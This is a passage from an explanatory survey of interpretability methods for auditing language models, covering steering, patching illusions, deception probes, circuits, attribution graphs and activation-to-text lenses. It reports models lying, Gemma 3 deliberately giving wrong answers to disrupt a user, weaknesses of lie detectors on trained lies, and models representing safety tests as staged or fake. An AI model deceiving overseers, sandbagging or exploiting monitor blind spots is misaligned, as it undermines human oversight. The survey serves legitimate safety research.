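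Steering needs a control too. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and looked at cases where it made something up. Steering away from a direction for spontaneous deception made 86% of these responses honest, and steering away from one for instructed deception made 97% honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. The number of cases was small, but the deception directions had a much larger effect than the random ones.

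In this experiment, deception was easiest to detect on the tokens of the response, but the directions that steered it best came from the last token of the prompt. Probes for spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 93% on the response tokens and only 53% at the last prompt token. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 50%.) Luikham points to a similar result by Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction showing whether a model knows about a subject is perpendicular to the one that makes it decline to answer.

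### How interventions mislead

An intervention can push activations outside their normal range. If a neuron's output is always between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on it staying there, so setting it to zero could disrupt the model regardless of what the neuron represents. This probably happened with Yavuz's 12 neurons. The model needed them to be on, but they carried no information about particular questions. In Luikham's experiment, steering with coefficients above 1 made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and made its responses less coherent.

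Disabling a component can lead to the opposite error, in which the component seems unimportant although the model was relying on it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that another component, normally inactive, can take over the disabled one's job.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler problem with patching along a direction. It takes only one more neuron to reproduce it in the toy network. The new neuron, $h_2$, is zero for every landmark, but the output would respond strongly if it ever became active:

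$$y = c + 0 \cdot h_1 + 3 \cdot h_2$$

The researcher patches from the Eiffel Tower text into the Colosseum text along the direction halfway between the two neurons, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, so patching adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$ to the Colosseum activation, giving $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$.

| Text and intervention | $c$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
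|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris |
| Colosseum | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Colosseum, both neurons patched | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Colosseum, patched along $v$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Paris |

Patching along $v$ changes the answer just as it would if $v$ represented the landmark's country, although the network normally uses neither neuron. The patch works because $h_1$ differs between the texts and $h_2$ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of $h_1$ disconnected and that of $h_2$ dormant, and they consider the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

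If an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the independent directions in its activation space have no effect on its output. A search for the direction with the largest effect can then combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues found an example in texts like the one about Anna and Ben. A direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

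A researcher can check for the illusion by patching the whole MLP activation, as in the third row of the table, or by removing the part of $v$ that the output matrix ignores and repeating the patch. In the toy network, this removal leaves only $h_2$, which is the same in both texts, so the patch does nothing. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream for the order of the names. It passed further tests, and they think patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

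*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the label, arguing that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the same MLP as containing two real representations of the variable, with effects that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer along the way. Whichever description is right, the toy example at least shows that a successful patch along one direction isn't enough by itself to identify the model's own mechanism.

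Attempts to locate facts have a similar problem. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find the layers where a model seemed to store a fact, then rewrote the fact by editing the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, found that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where an edit will work. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or better than any other.

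Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Patching an MLP's neurons by an amount $\delta$ along $v$ adds $\delta W_2 v$ to the MLP's output. An editor can get the same result by changing the weights to

$$W_2' = W_2 + \delta\,(W_2 v)\,k^\top$$

where $k$ is a vector chosen so that $k \cdot h = 1$ for the neuron outputs $h$ on the relevant text. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, even in a layer that never stored the fact.

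### What deception probes detect

Training a probe for deception requires examples of deception, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to deceive. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then had it begin the same factual statement each time, such as "The blue whale is the". They trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true instead.

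This probe had an AUC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The original work also reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a roleplaying dataset, with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) traced the 96% figure to a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

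Later that year, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models tell for different reasons. Existing detectors, including this probe, were close to chance on many of them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, repeated the test on Mistral Small 24B with four of its datasets. The table compares the AUC of a linear probe trained on other lies with that of a probe trained on half of the same dataset. (The second probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.)

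| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which training taught it to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

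An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe rated a random honest answer as more deceptive than a random lie 87% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The activations distinguish lies from honest answers within each dataset, but not along the direction the probe learned. Quadratic probes, which can also use products of activations, did no better on average, and neither did probes on sparse autoencoder features.

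A probe's performance depends more on its training instructions than on most other design choices. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied four things. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Over ten datasets, the standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689 and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Using the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose these after seeing the results. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. This is sensible for known risks but offers less protection against kinds of deception nobody has anticipated.

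Better probes may close some of the gap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes that can draw on every layer and token position at once, and reports that they detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest among 19 teams to build the best lie detector, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the thresholds a monitor would need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with it set to flag 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, while the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what Gemini had done. Such a probe can help an outsider detect signs of falsification in the record, but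 it has no access to Gemini's internal representations at the time.

### Why a "lie" may be something else

Most of these studies define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so researchers have to know what the model believes before they can label an example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways this can go wrong.

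The behaviour might be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may do so without aiming to mislead her. The model might also be playing a role. When a benchmark cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, it wrote a scene that described its posture and gaze. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, whereas it dropped an openly fictional role as soon as they asked.

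Cooney and colleagues also found simpler errors. They had another model check the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, using the Llama 3.3 70B responses. Its answer differed from the one marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model may have been wrong in some of these cases, but if it was right in many of them, a large share of the "lies" were correct answers.

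To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to each have a hidden belief that shows in their written reasoning. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. When translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, then denied knowing. The researchers compared how the same detectors performed on these models and on ordinary models whose prompts told or pressured them to lie.

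The median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked most lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. A new probe, which reads activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

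The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same secrecy about gender, the older probe performed at chance, so it doesn't detect this kind of lie. The new probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

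A detector trained on noisy labels can learn the wrong thing. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to report their own lies instead of training probes on activations. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. A detector trained on one false claim of inability recognised deliberately bad chess, while one trained on factual lies didn't recognise lies told in a role. The detectors transferred between situations with a similar surface form. About 25% of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

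### Tracing wrong answers under harm pressure

The hazardous multiple-choice questions show how a causal study can clarify an ambiguous label. Smith and colleagues found reason to doubt that Gemma 3 27B was lying to prevent harm, even though it answered questions correctly until the user mentioned a harmful purpose and then got them wrong. When told to reply with a single letter, it often gave the wrong one and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit.

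In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They then tested three explanations.

A feature that normally marks the correct option was still more active on that option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model had not come to represent the wrong answer as correct. Under harm pressure, the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward often attended to the wrong one. If the model had selected the correct answer and reversed it only at the end, those heads should have continued to carry the correct option forward. The remaining possibility was that something interfered with them.

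An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so researchers can break it into contributions from pairs of features. If the residual stream contains features $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$ at the position that is looking for an answer, and strengths $g_j$ at the position of an option, the score before scaling is roughly

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

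where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. One pair stood out. A feature active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative combined with features for harmful content to lower the score. For this pair, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the feature for correct answers.

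If this explanation is right, suppressing the refusal feature should restore the correct answers. Doing so raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, and attention shifted back towards the correct options. A probe could have shown that the model still represented the correct answer, but not why the model failed to give it.

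With two options, 48.1% is close to chance, and the researchers describe the attention patterns as muddled. This fits a refusal mechanism that disrupts the search for an answer better than it fits a plan to choose the wrong one. A benchmark that labels these responses as lies may partly be measuring refusal, at least in this model.

The explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answers, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the feature dictionary couldn't reconstruct, and the researchers haven't worked out how. They present the study as preliminary and describe no control that steers random features by the same amount. Still, a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the recovery to 93%, because the effect depends on one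 feature in the queries of particular heads and attention shifts in the predicted direction.

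## Circuits: how much of a computation they account for

Suppressing one refusal feature restored Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answers, but that experiment explained only one step in a longer computation. A circuit should contain every component that matters for a behaviour. Researchers can score how close a circuit comes to this, but the scores can conflict and depend on how they run the test.

### Criteria for a circuit, and a silent backup

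To score a circuit, researchers ablate parts of the network, which means overwriting their outputs with zeros, averages or values from another text. They then measure the behaviour, for example as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

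Here $m(M)$ is the average measurement for the whole network, $m(C)$ is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(\bar{C})$ is the average with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every component ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness score is 0, because the rest of the network shouldn't be able to produce the behaviour without it. Many researchers also want a circuit to be minimal, with no unnecessary components.

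If a network has a backup, no circuit may meet all three criteria. Suppose attention head A writes $a = x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is 1 if the text mentions a French landmark and 0 if it doesn't. Head B, in a later layer, writes only what A has failed to write, and the output $y$ is the sum of the two:

$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a), \qquad y = a + b$$

When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, component A writes 1, component B writes 0, and the output is 1. If a researcher sets A to zero, B writes 1 and the output stays the same. A therefore looks unimportant, although it produced the entire output in the original run.

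| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Faithfulness | Output without the circuit | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only B is perfectly faithful, even though B does nothing in a normal run. Both one-head circuits have imperfect completeness scores because each leaves out the other head. The circuit with both heads has perfect faithfulness and completeness scores but isn't minimal, because it stays faithful without B.

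In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small texts that mention two people, such as Anna and Ben, and that the model has to complete with the right name. When they ablated the attention heads that normally copy that name, other heads, called backup heads, took over. A researcher can expose the original heads' role by ablating them while holding the backup heads at their normal values, but has to find the backup heads first.

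Attention can also compensate without a separate backup. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between "Eiffel" and "Tower", and both tokens carry the same information. If a researcher removes the score for one, the softmax shifts nearly all the weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes using a flatter softmax when calculating gradients, to approximate the effect of removing both scores together.

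### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how much each feature contributed to one token of a model's answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the current version of the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes each step and many of the method's failures. In one example, the team prompts Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completes the prompt with "Austin".

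The researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

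The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for an 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because the researchers had kept only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence.

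The next step is to freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at the values they had on this prompt. Features then affect one another only through sums and fixed multiplications, so their contributions add up. But the graph no longer explains why a head attended to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not that a head attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph contained a feature that marked the correct option but didn't show how the model identified the right year. The later study of harm pressure partly addressed this problem by breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

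Researchers then add error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The rebuilt model now matches the original exactly on this prompt, but the error nodes guarantee that match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. An error node has no inputs and no known meaning, so any path traced back to one ends there. Haiku refused a request for malware that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Auditors often most want to understand how a model handles unusual inputs like this.

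With the errors in place, researchers can calculate the connections. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the paths between them. To take some made-up numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.5. The total input is 2.3, and known features account for 78% of it.

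The graph includes only active features, but a feature can also matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive, but the graph omits them unless someone adds them by hand. It would omit head B for the same reason.

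A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the answer. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt asking for an acronym. Its completeness score, a different measure from the one above, estimates how much of the important input comes from features still in the graph, so higher is better.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
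|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even after pruning, graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the parts that interest them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features, such as those that recognise a prompt as being about arithmetic.

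These results describe the rebuilt model, so the last step is to change features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and checked whether the result went in the expected direction, so a graph could pass this test and still be wrong about many individual connections.

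### Insight on a quarter of prompts

The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). In the paper's graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

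The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues interpret these as a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning, and they found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied. But a cross-layer transcoder could also produce such connections when the model has no shortcut. One Dallas feature could write "Texas" to an early layer's output and "Austin" to a later one, which takes one active feature instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this effect in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. It also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. A direct connection in a graph is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut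 in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For example, the team found that Haiku plans rhymes before writing a line of poetry, but they found features for the planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

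They warn that an audit based on this method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety. If it found no problem, that would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, one library supports models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and EleutherAI has released another library. Outsiders can therefore test the method on open models, but not on Claude.

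### How ablation changes the score

Scores for circuits depend heavily on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for texts with two names. The original test gave it a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, which values they substituted, and whether they ablated at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

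The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one text and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing for each text first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. On the real circuit, scores for individual texts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average could be good even if the circuit didn't explain many of the texts.

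Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had built by hand to calculate the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's activations with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential. But the output doesn't change if the replacement activations come from another text, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

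The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on the same four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which usually estimates each component's effect from gradients, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. In a separate test of locating variables inside activations, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found more faithful circuits by repeatedly resampling the data and favouring connections whose scores were consistent.

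The rankings still vary from method to method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which extends the benchmark to individual neurons and other units, traces most of the disagreement to MLPs. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but it can't show which form of ablation is right for an auditor's question.

### Circuits made of neurons

If transcoders introduce errors, researchers can trace the model's own neurons instead. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on the task of choosing a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars".

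Previous work had mostly used an MLP's output, which combines the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons separately made circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced a common attribution method, which needed ten gradient calculations, with a method that treats the network as linear around a given input and needs only one calculation. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has about 459,000 neurons per token.

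The number of neurons is small partly because of the task. The researchers set the other neurons to their averages over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb should come next. They also left the attention heads running. The 200 neurons therefore explain the choice between "is" and "are", but not the whole prediction. This is one reason the number is so much lower than inneratom-ai's 286,000 neurons for the largest Gemma 3 model, which had to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text. When the researchers pruned connections, they had to keep about 100,000 to maintain 80% faithfulness, far more than the number of neurons.

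Researchers used the same method to find the Dallas circuit in Llama. It selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. Because two different methods led to much the same explanation in two different models, the explanation is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

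This approach doesn't require training a transcoder and introduces no reconstruction error. However, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Models built to have small circuits

Some researchers train models that should be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. On simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with similar loss, and ablating the sparse model's circuits severely damaged its performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

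Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the OpenAI team doubts that they will ever match the most capable systems. The team is also experimenting with "bridges", linear maps between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, so that researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the small circuits don't reflect the models' actual computations.

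*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) instead limits the number of active neurons. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, but only the eight most active in each layer can contribute on any token. Descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

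For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer was enough to reach 95% of the model's original probability for the next word, and the median was 12. On a prompt about a girl who brushed her hair and "looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror". Removing those three still left 90% of it, because other pathways supported the same word. On two prompts, removing a circuit of 50 neurons left more than a fifth of the original probability. Even a model designed for small circuits has enough redundancy that a circuit can reproduce its prediction without including every pathway that supports it.

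Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to test transcoders. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, each with the right number of entries and the right number active. The average similarity between a neuron's true output vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 would be perfect. Transcoders are the better choice, but they recovered the neurons imperfectly even under these favourable conditions.

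The stories use simple language, and the model is too small to represent much abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about scaling because, in their experiments, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 at the same loss required MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide. They are extrapolating from very small models.

### From a mechanism to a guarantee

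Ablation tests a circuit only on the texts a researcher tries. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed using a model's mechanism to prove how well the model performs on every possible input. They studied transformers with one attention head and no MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

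The most direct proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works, and it would be impossible for a language model. A shorter proof relies on the mechanism, in which the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how such a proof works. Suppose the head's attention score rises by 3 with each step up in value. Attention to the largest number is weakest when the other three numbers are equal and only one smaller, and even then the largest number's weight is

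$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 3} \approx 0.87$$

If the head adds 10 times a number's attention weight to that number's logit, the right answer gets at least 8.7 and any other number gets at most 1.3. The right answer leads by 7.4 or more, and this one calculation covers all 16.8 million lists. (If the largest number appears more than once, its lead only grows.)

The rest of the network also adds small, irregular contributions. Proving that they never reduce the lead by more than 2 in total would guarantee that the model is always right, but it may require checking a huge number of combinations. A shorter proof would use a separate limit for each contribution. If there are four and each could reduce the lead by 2, the proof has to allow for a reduction of 8, which is more than the lead. It then can't guarantee the right answer, even if the four contributions never reach their limits together.

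Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models, measuring a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, which is useful to an auditor. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. A large language model would have far more of these errors, spread over many layers.

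### Whether networks are too complex for this

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expect such difficulties. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of parts. Scientists usually study such systems through larger patterns. Meteorologists, for instance, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

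They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. As an example of much effort yielding little, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months on one task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The components the researchers identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

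The compression argument is persuasive about complete explanations. The proofs show a small-scale version of it, since a shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee. But explaining one answer doesn't require explaining the whole model. Someone can work out how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin without knowing how it writes poetry, and the explanation correctly predicted what would happen when researchers substituted California for Texas. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay appeared two months after that result but doesn't discuss it.

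Auditors usually want to know what a model does across many prompts, and on this question the evidence favours the objection. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found most connections between features hard to interpret outside a particular prompt. Addition was an exception, because they could examine all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, one set of features computed the last digit of the sum while another estimated its size. Even for addition, they mislabelled several features when they relied on samples of ordinary text, and they expect the problem to be worse for something as hard to define as refusal.

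Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing entire layers. They conclude that studying individual components reveals much less than studying how they are organised. Heads A and B suggest a different reading, since removing either changes nothing even though the mechanism is simple and each head has a definite role.

Their preferred alternative is representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to monitor or change behaviour. It doesn't require a full circuit, but the deception probes that failed on new kinds of lies relied on such patterns. Meteorologists can trust large-scale patterns partly because they check their forecasts against the weather every day, whereas an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour has few chances to check.

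## Translating activations into text

An auditor who finds a suspicious passage in a transcript may want to know what the model was representing when it wrote it. Several recent methods describe an activation in words, without first splitting it into neurons or dictionary entries. These methods are easier to use than a circuit graph, but their descriptions are harder to check.

### Reading words off a layer

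The logit lens, an early method for translating activations into text, takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the logits, skipping the remaining layers. For early layers, the top-scoring tokens are often meaningless because those layers represent information in a form that the matrix wasn't trained to decode.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would shift the final vector for the same token and for every later one. The gradients for one pair of positions form a matrix called a Jacobian, which they averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

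$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $W$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The input is an activation, and the output is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

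Averaging makes the list informative. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which a model can answer without writing "spider". With invented numbers, strengthening the "spider" direction on that prompt might raise the logit for "eight" by 2 and for "spider" by 0.3. On most other prompts it would have no effect on "eight", so the averages over 1,000 prompts might be 0.01 for "eight" and 0.4 for "spider". The lens would then list "spider", the intermediate step, ahead of the answer.

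When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens listed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even where the model's output didn't mention them. In a model trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick".

In some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as staged. A list of words is only suggestive, but the researchers also found that removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

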